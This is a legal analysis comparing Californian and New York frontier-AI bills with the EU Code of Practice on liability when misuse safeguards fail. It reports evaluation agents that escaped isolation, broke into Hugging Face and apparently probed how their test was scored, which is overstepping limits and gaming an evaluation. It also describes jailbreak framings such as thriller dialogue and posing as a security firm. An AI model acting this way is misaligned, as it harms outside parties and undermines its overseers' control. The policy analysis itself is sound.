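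SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require the casualties or losses to come from a single incident. If twenty people exploited the same weakness in a filter over a year, and each used the model's help to make a chemical weapon that seriously injured five others, there would be 100 victims, but no incident would come near the threshold. The first RAISE Act had no such condition. It covered harm that a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model had caused or enabled, so a court could arguably have counted the victims together.

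The Code limits its scope mainly by what a model can do, and it has no casualty figures. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission reproduces in an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter, covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. Regardless of this limit, Measure 2.1 requires companies to identify the four specified risks in every case.

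Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The examples they must consider include threats to infrastructure, democratic processes and public mental health, as well as non-consensual sexual images. A single such image falls far below the American thresholds, but a model that produced them at a large enough scale might pose a systemic risk under the Code.

Harmful manipulation is the clearest example of a misuse that only the Code names. It covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It would include a government using a model to hold thousands of deceptive conversations with foreign voters. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms concerned public safety and security, so it would have been a poor fit for election interference. The later American texts would cover deception only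 under another heading, e.g., if a model ran a fraud without supervision and stole more than $1 billion.

### Information that is already public

Three of the American texts exclude harm from information that people could obtain elsewhere, because a developer should not have to refuse to tell chemistry students what their textbooks already contain. The wording of this exclusion changed between SB 1047 and the later laws, with some odd effects.

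SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. Covered models were only the largest and most expensive ones, so a smaller model that anyone could download would have counted as a public source. As these smaller models improved, developers of the largest models could have claimed the exclusion for more and more dangerous information. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act prevent this by requiring the public source to be something other than a foundation model, whatever its size.

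The later laws drop the reference to an ordinary person. A procedure in an obscure technical journal might have fallen outside SB 1047's exclusion because few people could reasonably find it, but it may well count as publicly accessible under SB 53. But SB 53 also requires the public version to exist in "a substantially similar form". If a model assembles a working method from forty scattered articles, no single article contains what the user received, so the developer would have difficulty claiming the exclusion. The developer would have the same difficulty if the model explained why a user's own experiment failed.

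The first RAISE Act has no exclusion for public information, so a developer whose model repeated a textbook would have had to argue that it did not "materially enable" the harm. The Code has no such exclusion either, but a model that gives an attacker only what they could find in a library doesn't significantly lower the barriers for them.

All the American texts except the first RAISE Act also exclude harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Attackers usually combine a model with ordinary hacking tools, so a developer would argue about how much the model added. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also exclude lawful federal government activity, which would cover an intelligence agency's authorised use of a model against a foreign network.

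### Harm by an intervening human

In most cases of misuse, somebody decides to do harm after the developer has released the model. The first RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, attributes harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" to the developer's activities only if three conditions are met. The activities must have been a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct must have been reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and it must have been reasonably possible to prevent or mitigate the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

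The last condition suits misuse safeguards well, because a stronger filter is a different design and better protection of the weights is a security measure. Foreseeability is harder, because a developer could argue that no particular biological attack is ever probable, even if somebody will probably try to misuse its model. If a court accepted this, the Act's clause on weapons would cover almost nothing, since people make and use nearly all such weapons. A court would more likely have asked whether the developer should have expected this kind of misuse.

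New York's replacement dropped the rule. It kept the first Act's provision letting a developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but the provision does not guarantee that the argument will succeed. SB 53 contains neither the rule nor this provision and relies on the words "materially contribute". None of the texts lets a developer escape responsibility simply because a criminal made the final decision.

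### Expert help with a biological weapon

A user could disguise a request as a vaccine project, get past the model's refusals and obtain guidance that a trained virologist might give on producing a dangerous pathogen. Every text covers the risk of a resulting attack if enough people could die.

The texts differ on weaker help. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require "expert-level assistance", which probably refers to the quality of the help rather than the skill of the person receiving it. A novice who gets expert advice would therefore be within the definition. Help at the level of a good undergraduate might not be, even if it was the one thing the attacker lacked. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required only that the model had materially enabled the harm.

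The EU Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increase the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use. A model that helped an experienced chemist make an existing weapon much deadlier could qualify. The Code also covers accidents, such as a careless but well-meaning researcher releasing a pathogen after following a model's advice. The American provisions on weapons would not apply in that case because nobody had made a weapon.

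### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a criminal gang tricks a model into entering the control systems of California's grid by claiming to work for an electricity company. The gang chooses the target, reads the model's reports and approves each stage. The power fails for several days in winter, and hundreds of people die.

SB 1047 would have covered this attack. In the California Legislature's final text of the bill, critical harm includes mass casualties from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have applied whether the model ran the attack or a person typed the commands it suggested, however closely the gang supervised the work.

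The corresponding words in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision that is either a cyberattack" or one of four crimes. On the narrow reading, the gang supervises the attack by approving each stage, so the attack falls outside the definition however many people die. The grammar supports this reading, because the condition comes before "either" and so applies to cyberattacks as well as to the crimes. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the non-profit Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, lists an "autonomous cyberattack", and the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also applies the oversight condition to cyberattacks.

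The drafting history supports the same reading. Senator Wiener wrote both Californian bills. SB 1047 had a separate clause on cyberattacks, which covered models that gave precise instructions for them, and its clause on other crimes applied when a model acted with only "limited" human oversight. SB 53 has no clause on instructions, and the corresponding clause applies only when there is "no meaningful" human oversight. These changes were probably deliberate, but a court may give them little weight because SB 1047 never became law.

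The broad reading starts from the word "meaningful". In debates about AI, human oversight usually means that a responsible person can notice when a system is doing harm and stop it. Criminals who watch a model to make sure it does harm don't provide that kind of oversight. California's finding about "malicious uses", which mentions AI-enabled hacking, and the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally both support this reading. If the narrow reading is right, the main definition covers malicious hacking only when the hackers leave the model to work alone.

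A lawyer could also define "conduct" more narrowly. If a gang directs a campaign but the model spends a night breaking into one network with no one watching, that night's work is arguably conduct with no meaningful supervision, even if a person chose the network and read the results in the morning.

A 2025 cyber espionage campaign shows how hard the line may be to draw. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September and described it on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Claude by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences, then targeted about 30 organisations, including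 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

On the narrow reading, the answer could depend on the 10 to 20 percent of the work that people did. If they chose the targets and decided to go further, they controlled the campaign despite doing little of the work. On the broad reading, the deciding fact is that Claude performed most of the intrusions without step-by-step direction. The broad reading fits the facts better, because a person who doesn't follow what a model is doing for most of an operation can hardly be supervising that part of it.

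The campaign is only an example of conduct here, because it took place before SB 53 came into force and nothing in Anthropic's announcement or the law firm's summary suggests harm on the scale of the American thresholds. Stolen trade secrets are intangible property, but a company whose files have been copied still has the files, so it isn't clear how much property it has lost.

For the gang that approves every stage, the narrow reading is more convincing. The text doesn't limit oversight to well-intentioned people, so a court adopting the broad reading would have to add that limit. The narrow reading does have a strange result, since two gangs could cause identical blackouts and the law would cover only the one that exercised less oversight. The broad reading is even weaker in New York, because the amended RAISE Act has neither the finding on malicious uses nor the instruction on liberal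 construction.

Another clause that might apply covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A jailbroken model does what its developer tried to prevent, but the clause probably does not apply because the user is the one who evades the developer's controls, and the model remains under the user's control.

The first RAISE Act had the same gap for a slightly different reason. It had no clause on cyberattacks, so an attack on the grid had to qualify as a crime by a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention". The crimes included aiding and abetting, which normally requires somebody else to commit the main offence. This suggests that a human criminal's involvement did not automatically take a case outside the Act. But the model still had to help without meaningful human intervention, and a gang intervenes when it requests and approves each step.

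The narrower wording is defensible because security staff need much of the same help as attackers, such as finding a flaw in a network or writing code that demonstrates it. A rule about "precise instructions" might have pushed developers to refuse these requests. That is less of a concern for chemical weapons, since few people have a legitimate need for a nerve agent. Legislators could reasonably have chosen to focus on models that replace a skilled attacker, a category that will grow as models become able to work alone for longer.

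The gap may also have less effect on the design of safeguards than on what happens after an attack. Before release, a developer cannot know how closely criminals will supervise its model. If the model can attack a grid by itself, unsupervised use is foreseeable and the framework has to address it. The filters and account checks that stop such use should stop supervised attacks too. But if the model can only advise a human hacker, its developer could test whether it can carry out a major attack alone, find that it can't, and ignore how much its advice helps a skilled person, which would have been a serious omission under SB 1047.

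The EU Code's definition of cyber offence covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, through automated discovery of weaknesses, the writing of attack code, or use during an operation. Because the definition does not depend on supervision, it would cover the gang in either version of the case, as well as campaigns of the kind Anthropic disclosed.

### Stolen weights and removed safeguards

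A thief could copy the weights of an unreleased model, retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and give the result to others. The texts cover this theft because of what the thief or a recipient might do next. None of them treats the theft itself as a disaster.

In the American texts, the word "storage" is important for harm done with stolen models. SB 1047 covered only harm that resulted from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model, and the first RAISE Act covered harm from a developer's "use, storage, or release". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act refer to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Without the word "storage", a developer could more easily have argued that it never released the model and that the thief alone caused the harm.

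If the stolen copy helps someone make a chemical weapon, all four American texts cover the resulting risk. Under the first RAISE Act, the thief and the weapon-maker would both be intervening humans, and the developer's position would depend on whether better security could reasonably have prevented the theft. If someone directs the copy in an attack on a power grid, the gap in the later laws applies again, because removing the safeguards doesn't change how much the criminals supervise the model.

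Under SB 1047, a stolen copy that was run without its separate filters but otherwise unchanged would still have been a derivative. A copy retrained for less than ten million dollars would not have counted as one, so the Attorney General would have had to rely on the original model's part in the harm. This should have been possible, since the copy would have got nearly all its abilities from the original.

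The EU Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes a model's vulnerability to theft and to the removal of its safeguards, weak infrastructure security, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. A company must therefore consider theft when it assesses each of the four risks, in addition to protecting the model's weights under Commitment 6. If its model is weaker than a downloadable one, the company is exempt from protecting the weights but must still consider theft in its risk assessments.

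### An agent that breaks into another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers several days later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

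Unlike in the power grid example, no user misused the model here. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act can cover an attack that nobody ordered more easily than one that criminals planned, because their cyberattack clause applies when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. Such a break-in is still a cyberattack, and a developer that learns days later what its agents did has probably not exercised meaningful oversight. The clause on evading a developer's control may also apply.

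The obstacle is the incident's scale, since nothing made public about it suggests more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in lost property. It is still evidence that a larger incident is foreseeable, and a developer ought to consider that when describing how it manages the risk from internal use of its models. The laws exclude third-party evaluation from the definition of "deploy", but their definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's development and use of a model, so a test can create such a risk.

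The earlier texts covered this kind of conduct but applied fewer duties to it. SB 1047's clause on crimes with limited oversight fits an unauthorised break-in, and the bill's cybersecurity and general care duties applied during testing. Its safeguards duty and ban on release did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", but the Attorney General could have argued that a test which let agents reach another company's network was not reasonable. The first RAISE Act was weaker because its main duties applied only before deployment, and it excluded evaluation from "deploy" without requiring the evaluation to be reasonable. A developer could therefore have caused a critical harm during a test without breaching the Act's safeguards duty or its ban on deployment.

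The EU Code covers the whole life of a model, including development. The agents' conduct fits its definition of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It may also fit cyber offence, though that definition mainly covers help for malicious actors. Even if the damage was small, a signatory would have to consider such an incident before deciding that the risk of continuing was acceptable.

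| Case | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User obtains expert help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered, if the conditions on intervening humans are met | Covered | Covered |
| Criminals direct an attack on a power grid | Covered, including precise instructions | Probably not covered | Probably not covered if they supervise closely; arguable if they leave most of the work to the model | Covered |
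| Thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards | Covered through later harm; less certain for cheaply retrained copies | Covered through later harm, on the same conditions | Covered through later harm, except closely supervised cyberattacks | Covered as a source of systemic risk |
| Developer's agent breaks into a company during a test | Conduct covered, but some duties exclude reasonable evaluation | Conduct covered, but the main duties exclude evaluation | Covered if a similar incident could reach the thresholds | Covered as loss of control |

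## What must be proved when a misuse safeguard fails

Suppose a developer's testers report a flaw in a model's weapons filter two weeks before launch. The filter blocks plain questions about nerve agents but lets through about one in five of them when a user presents them as dialogue for a thriller. Managers read the report and launch on schedule. The model can give expert-level help, so all five texts cover the risk. The enforcer has a copy of the report.

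What an enforcer must prove after a misuse safeguard fails differs a good deal between laws, and this matters more than whether the safeguard counts as safety or security. Under SB 1047, the enforcer would have had to prove carelessness or an unreasonable risk, and a court could have imposed a penalty only if there was also harm or an imminent threat. The original RAISE Act required proof of inadequate safeguards but not of harm. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the enforcer must show that the developer broke a promise, made a false statement or produced a defective document. In the EU, the Commission must show that the developer intentionally or negligently failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

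None of the four American texts sets a standard of proof for the Attorney General's case, so the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, would apply, and a fact would have to be more likely true than not. SB 53 does set standards in its whistleblower provisions, which could matter here because the testers' report may reach the state through an employee. An employee who claims retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

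### Carelessness and harm under SB 1047

Under section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a court judging reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so following a poor protocol exactly would not have been a complete defence.

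In the example, the testing would count in the developer's favour because it found the flaw, but the decision to launch anyway would count against the developer. The comparison with other developers could help either side. If rival filters failed just as often, the developer could argue that it had met the industry standard, although the Attorney General would answer that its rivals had not necessarily launched after a written warning.

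Much of the evidence would also have come from records the bill required. Developers would have had to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Within 30 days of first releasing a model, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. An officer who knew about the one-in-five result would have had to either include it in the statement or sign one that omitted it.

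Placement affected the proof in two small ways. The four considerations applied to duties of "reasonable care", such as the safeguards duty. They may not have formally applied to the cybersecurity duty, which required "reasonable" protections, though a court would probably have weighed the same facts. The state would also have had to prove a link to critical harm unless the court accepted the filter as a cybersecurity protection.

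The ban on release required different proof. The Attorney General would have had to show that an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but not that the developer was careless. A developer that had taken every precaution a sensible company would take could still have broken the ban if the remaining risk was serious enough.

Section 22606(a)(1) would have allowed a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The harm could have fallen far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. Harm to one person poisoned with the model's help would have been enough if the Attorney General could show that the weak filter caused the injury.

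If nobody had been hurt, the argument would have been about the word "imminent". The Attorney General could say that a model that gives nerve-agent instructions in response to one in five disguised requests is an imminent risk from launch. The developer would reply that the risk was not imminent until somebody with the means to make the weapon tried to use it. Both readings are reasonable, and I suspect most courts would have wanted some sign of an actual attempt.

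Even without harm or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction ordering the developer to repair the filter or withdraw the model. The bill also allowed monetary damages, and punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code. That section requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The testers' report would have been the main evidence. The developer couldn't have used its terms of service to shift liability to customers, because the bill made such clauses void.

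### Inadequate safeguards under the first RAISE Act

New York's first version left out the condition about harm. Under section 1422 of the New York State Senate's 2025 text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty or an injunction for any violation of section 1421, which contained the safeguards duty, the ban on deployment and the duty to implement a protocol. The penalty depended on the severity of the violation.

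In the weak filter case, the Attorney General would have had to show that the safeguards were not "appropriate" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Act did not require proof that anyone knew of the weakness, although knowledge would have made the violation look more severe. The developer might have answered that the filter was only one of several barriers, since it also checked customers' identities and watched for suspicious accounts. It could also have blamed whoever used the model's answers.

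Failing to implement the protocol and failing to implement appropriate safeguards were both violations of section 1421, with the same maximum penalty. Where the filter was placed could therefore have changed the number of violations but not the maximum penalty for each. The Act did not specify whether two breaches from one launch would count as a first and a subsequent violation.

Section 1421(5) offered another route by prohibiting a developer from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in or regarding the documents it had to produce. If the published protocol described the filter as reliable and left out the one-in-five result, the report the managers had received would be strong evidence of knowledge.

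### Broken promises under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

Under section 22757.15 of SB 53, a large frontier developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Launching a model with a weak filter is not on this list, so the result in the example depends on what the developer wrote.

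Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release a model above the biological or chemical threshold unless testers fail to get weapons help in at least 95 percent of attempts. Testers succeed in about 20 percent of disguised attempts, and the developer releases the model anyway. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would need the framework, the test results and proof of the launch date, but would not have to show carelessness or harm. The violation would be easier to prove than the equivalent one under SB 1047.

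If the framework instead promises "layered mitigations appropriate to the level of risk", a developer with a filter and account checks can say that these are layers. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company's managers misapplied the word "appropriate" in their own document. That is close to the reasonable-care inquiry that SB 53 was supposed to replace, except that the court would have no list of considerations to guide it.

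The third possibility is that the developer publicly describes the filter as effective. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and compliance with the framework. Unlike the first RAISE Act, it doesn't require the state to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the developer would have difficulty claiming that exemption with the testers' report on file.

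SB 53 does not mention omissions. A developer that said nothing about the filter would probably not breach the ban on false statements. But the transparency report must summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments, and a summary that left out the most important result might not be a "compliant document".

The good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could still be penalised for failing to comply with it, though the honest mistake might reduce the penalty.

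Even with this proof, the state can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones. Section 22757.15 provides only for monetary penalties. If the Attorney General proves that a filter falls short of the framework, the section does not empower the court to order its repair.

Section 1427 of the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate bill S 8828) lists the same four grounds, restricts penalties to large frontier developers, and drops the original Act's express power to seek an injunction. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek injunctions against repeated illegal acts in business, but a single launch might not qualify.

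Under section 1428, the DFS office can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement or puts false information in one. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a weak filter would not trigger this penalty.

The DFS office's rule-making power under section 1429 could matter more. If the office required developers to report how often testers get past their weapons filters, a missing report would probably count as a failure to transmit a required document under section 1427. The state could then prove a violation without interpreting the developer's framework.

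### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early allegation under SB 53 shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's risk levels and safeguards. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

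The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the launch broke SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that the framework required special safeguards for a model at this level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. These safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, rather than to stop people from misusing it.

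OpenAI did apply misuse safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project's complaint therefore tests how SB 53 enforces a company's promises, and only indirectly tests how it treats weak filters.

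OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests. It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's launch safety report.

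Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found them unambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have settled any doubt about the wording before launch.

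The critics have the stronger argument about timing. If the clarification changed what the framework required, it was a material change, and SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification. If it changed nothing, a court would have to interpret the original words, and OpenAI's later explanation would be only one piece of evidence of what they meant.

OpenAI's position on autonomy is harder to dismiss. The Attorney General would have to prove that the framework required the safeguards for this model. If the safeguards depended on autonomy, and nobody could measure autonomy well, the state might fail to meet the civil standard of proof even if its suspicions were right. A company that writes a vague threshold and tests for it with proxies therefore has some protection, whether or not it intended this.

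When Nolan asked about the allegation, the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by mid-November 2026. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder argued that a model that had worked alone for days plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

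Outside experts also thought that the models might have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But one part of the definition refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

If the Preparedness Framework is the document OpenAI publishes to satisfy SB 53, the company has been legally required to comply with it since January 2026, although that July report called it a voluntary commitment. OpenAI did choose its contents freely.

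### Claims outside the frontier AI laws

SB 53 leaves other remedies in place, and California's first major case against a frontier developer relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision.

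The complaint concerns experimental agents that escaped from a test, and the state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models. The same reasoning could still apply to a weak filter. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. A developer that read the testers' report and then advertised its weapons filter as reliable could face much the same accusation, and the state would not need to prove a catastrophic risk.

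A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can also lead to an injunction, which SB 53's penalty section does not offer. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53, and a court might reach that number quickly if it counted each misled customer separately.

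In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The claims were untested in court when the state filed them, and public nuisance is an especially uncertain fit. The state argues that the potential harm to internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court would find it harder to weigh harm against social value for a filter on a product that millions of people use for ordinary work.

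Four non-profit groups used the same law days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and its title mentions only injunctive relief. California courts let plaintiffs base a claim of an "unlawful" practice on the breach of another statute. It is unsettled whether private groups could use a breach of SB 53 this way, because only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalty.

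### Article 55 and the effect of signing the Code

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a general-purpose model provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. Managers who read the testers' report and launched anyway would have trouble denying negligence. The Commission would still have to prove the infringement, which for a weak filter means a failure to assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b).

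If the developer has signed the Code, the Commission can judge it against a detailed standard. A filter that a well-known trick defeats one time in five has poor robustness by most standards, so it would probably fall short of Measure 5.1. The company's framework would show what it expected of a model at that risk tier. The company should also have stated the filter's limitations in its model report, so the Commission could check whether it disclosed to the AI Office what its testers had reported to managers.

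Breaching the Code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that does so can no longer rely on the Code to show compliance with Article 55. It could try to show compliance another way, for example by arguing that its account checks made up for the weak filter.

The Commission would have no agreed text to rely on against a developer that has not signed, so the two sides would first argue over how robust a filter has to be. A signatory avoids most of that argument but gives up some flexibility in exchange. Signing may even make it easier to prove the case against a company that knew its filter was weak.

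Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine. The Act does not fix a discount, and a signatory that knowingly ignored its commitments would be unlikely to get one. The maximum fine is the same whether the Commission treats a jailbreak as a failure of safety or of cybersecurity. If it followed recital 115 and chose cybersecurity, it would cite point (d) of Article 55(1) instead of point (b).

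### The maximum penalties compared

The table shows how each text would apply to a developer that spent $500 million on computing to train the model and had worldwide turnover of $20 billion in the previous year.

| Text | Basis of the maximum | First violation | Later violation | Harm needed for a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, § 22606(a)(1) | 10%, then 30%, of the model's training compute cost | $50 million | $150 million | Yes, or an imminent risk or threat |
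| First RAISE Act, § 1422 | Fixed amounts | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| SB 53, § 22757.15 | Fixed amount per violation | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Amended RAISE Act, § 1427 | Fixed amounts | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million | $600 million | No |

These are maximum penalties, and the three American laws with fixed amounts all tie the penalty to the severity of the violation. SB 1047 would have priced the computing at average market rates for cloud services, regardless of what the developer paid.

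The fixed penalty caps in the first RAISE Act equal SB 1047's percentages applied to a model that cost $100 million to train. Since that was also SB 1047's cost threshold, SB 1047's cap for an ordinary covered model would always have been higher than New York's, and the gap would have widened as training became more expensive. But New York could have imposed its smaller penalty before anyone was hurt.

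For this developer, $1 million is roughly 26 minutes of turnover and $600 million is about 11 days. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a launch by a month to repair a filter. The publicity from a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer would probably matter more.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty per violation but does not define a violation, so the total a developer could face is uncertain. If a filter fell short of the framework for 90 days, the state could argue for 90 violations and the developer for one. The count is also unclear if the developer sells three models that share the filter. Even 90 violations would bring the maximum to $90 million, well below the EU's.

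### Audits as a means of proof

The example assumed that the enforcer already had the testers' report. In practice, the enforcer may not know the report exists, and obtaining it can be difficult. California alleges in its November complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

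SB 1047's annual audit would have reduced this difficulty. The auditor would have been entitled to unredacted materials and would have had to produce a signed report assessing the developer's compliance, any violations and its internal controls. The Attorney General could have obtained the full report on request, and the public would have seen a redacted copy. The audit covered all the developer's duties under section 22603, not only whether it had followed its protocol, so an auditor who found the one-in-five result and no repair would have had to consider whether the safeguards were reasonable.

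The audit would also have helped to prove knowledge, because once an auditor had reported the flaw, managers could not plausibly claim that the testers' warning had never reached them. To discourage auditors from ignoring flaws, the bill prohibited knowing misrepresentations in the report and provided for penalties against auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly.

An annual audit was a limited check on a misuse filter. A filter can fail within days of launch, when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, and the auditor might arrive eleven months later. The developer also chose and paid the auditor, and could have used a favourable report in its defence as evidence of reasonable care.

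SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not require audits. This matters because proving a broken promise requires comparing a public document with private conduct, and evidence of that conduct is hard to get. Checking compliance with a framework is also simpler for an auditor than judging reasonable care, provided that the framework is specific enough to check.

States took up audits again in 2026, with Illinois's SB 315 and California's legislation on AI auditors. How useful any audit law is as a source of proof about misuse safeguards depends largely on whether auditors must attack the filter themselves or may rely on the developer's records, and on whether the enforcer can read the unredacted findings. An auditor who checks only that a company has a testing procedure would pass the developer in the example, since its testers followed the procedure and found the flaw.

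## Which regulator hears of a failure and which one acts

Under all four American texts, the state's Attorney General can sue over a weak weapons filter. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would also have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General. Under SB 53, developers report them to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and under the amended RAISE Act, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS). Neither office can sue. In Europe, the Commission receives the reports through its AI Office and also imposes the fines.

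| Text | Receives documents | Receives incident reports | Writes rules | Sues or fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Attorney General | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency, with approval from the Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General |
| First RAISE Act | Attorney General and homeland security division | Attorney General and homeland security division | Nobody | Attorney General |
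| SB 53 | OES, for summaries of risk from internal use | OES | OES, only to accept federal reporting standards | Attorney General |
| Amended RAISE Act | DFS office, for registration and summaries of risk from internal use | DFS office | DFS office | Attorney General; DFS office for registration failures and unpaid fees |
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Commission, within limits set by the Act | Commission |

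### The earlier texts

Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, a developer would have had to send the Attorney General redacted copies of its protocol and audit report, a signed yearly statement of compliance, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit. If a weapons filter failed, the Attorney General would therefore have learned of it while already holding the developer's commitments, and could have sued over them.

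The Government Operations Agency, which deals mostly with the state's own administration, would have written the rules. From 2027 it would have issued yearly regulations on computing thresholds and audits, plus guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance could have described the developers' duties more specifically, so it was the natural place to explain how well a filter should resist jailbreaks, but developers would only have had to consider it.

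The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. Its nine members would have included one expert in each of three fields relevant to guidance on misuse filters: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; AI safety; and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

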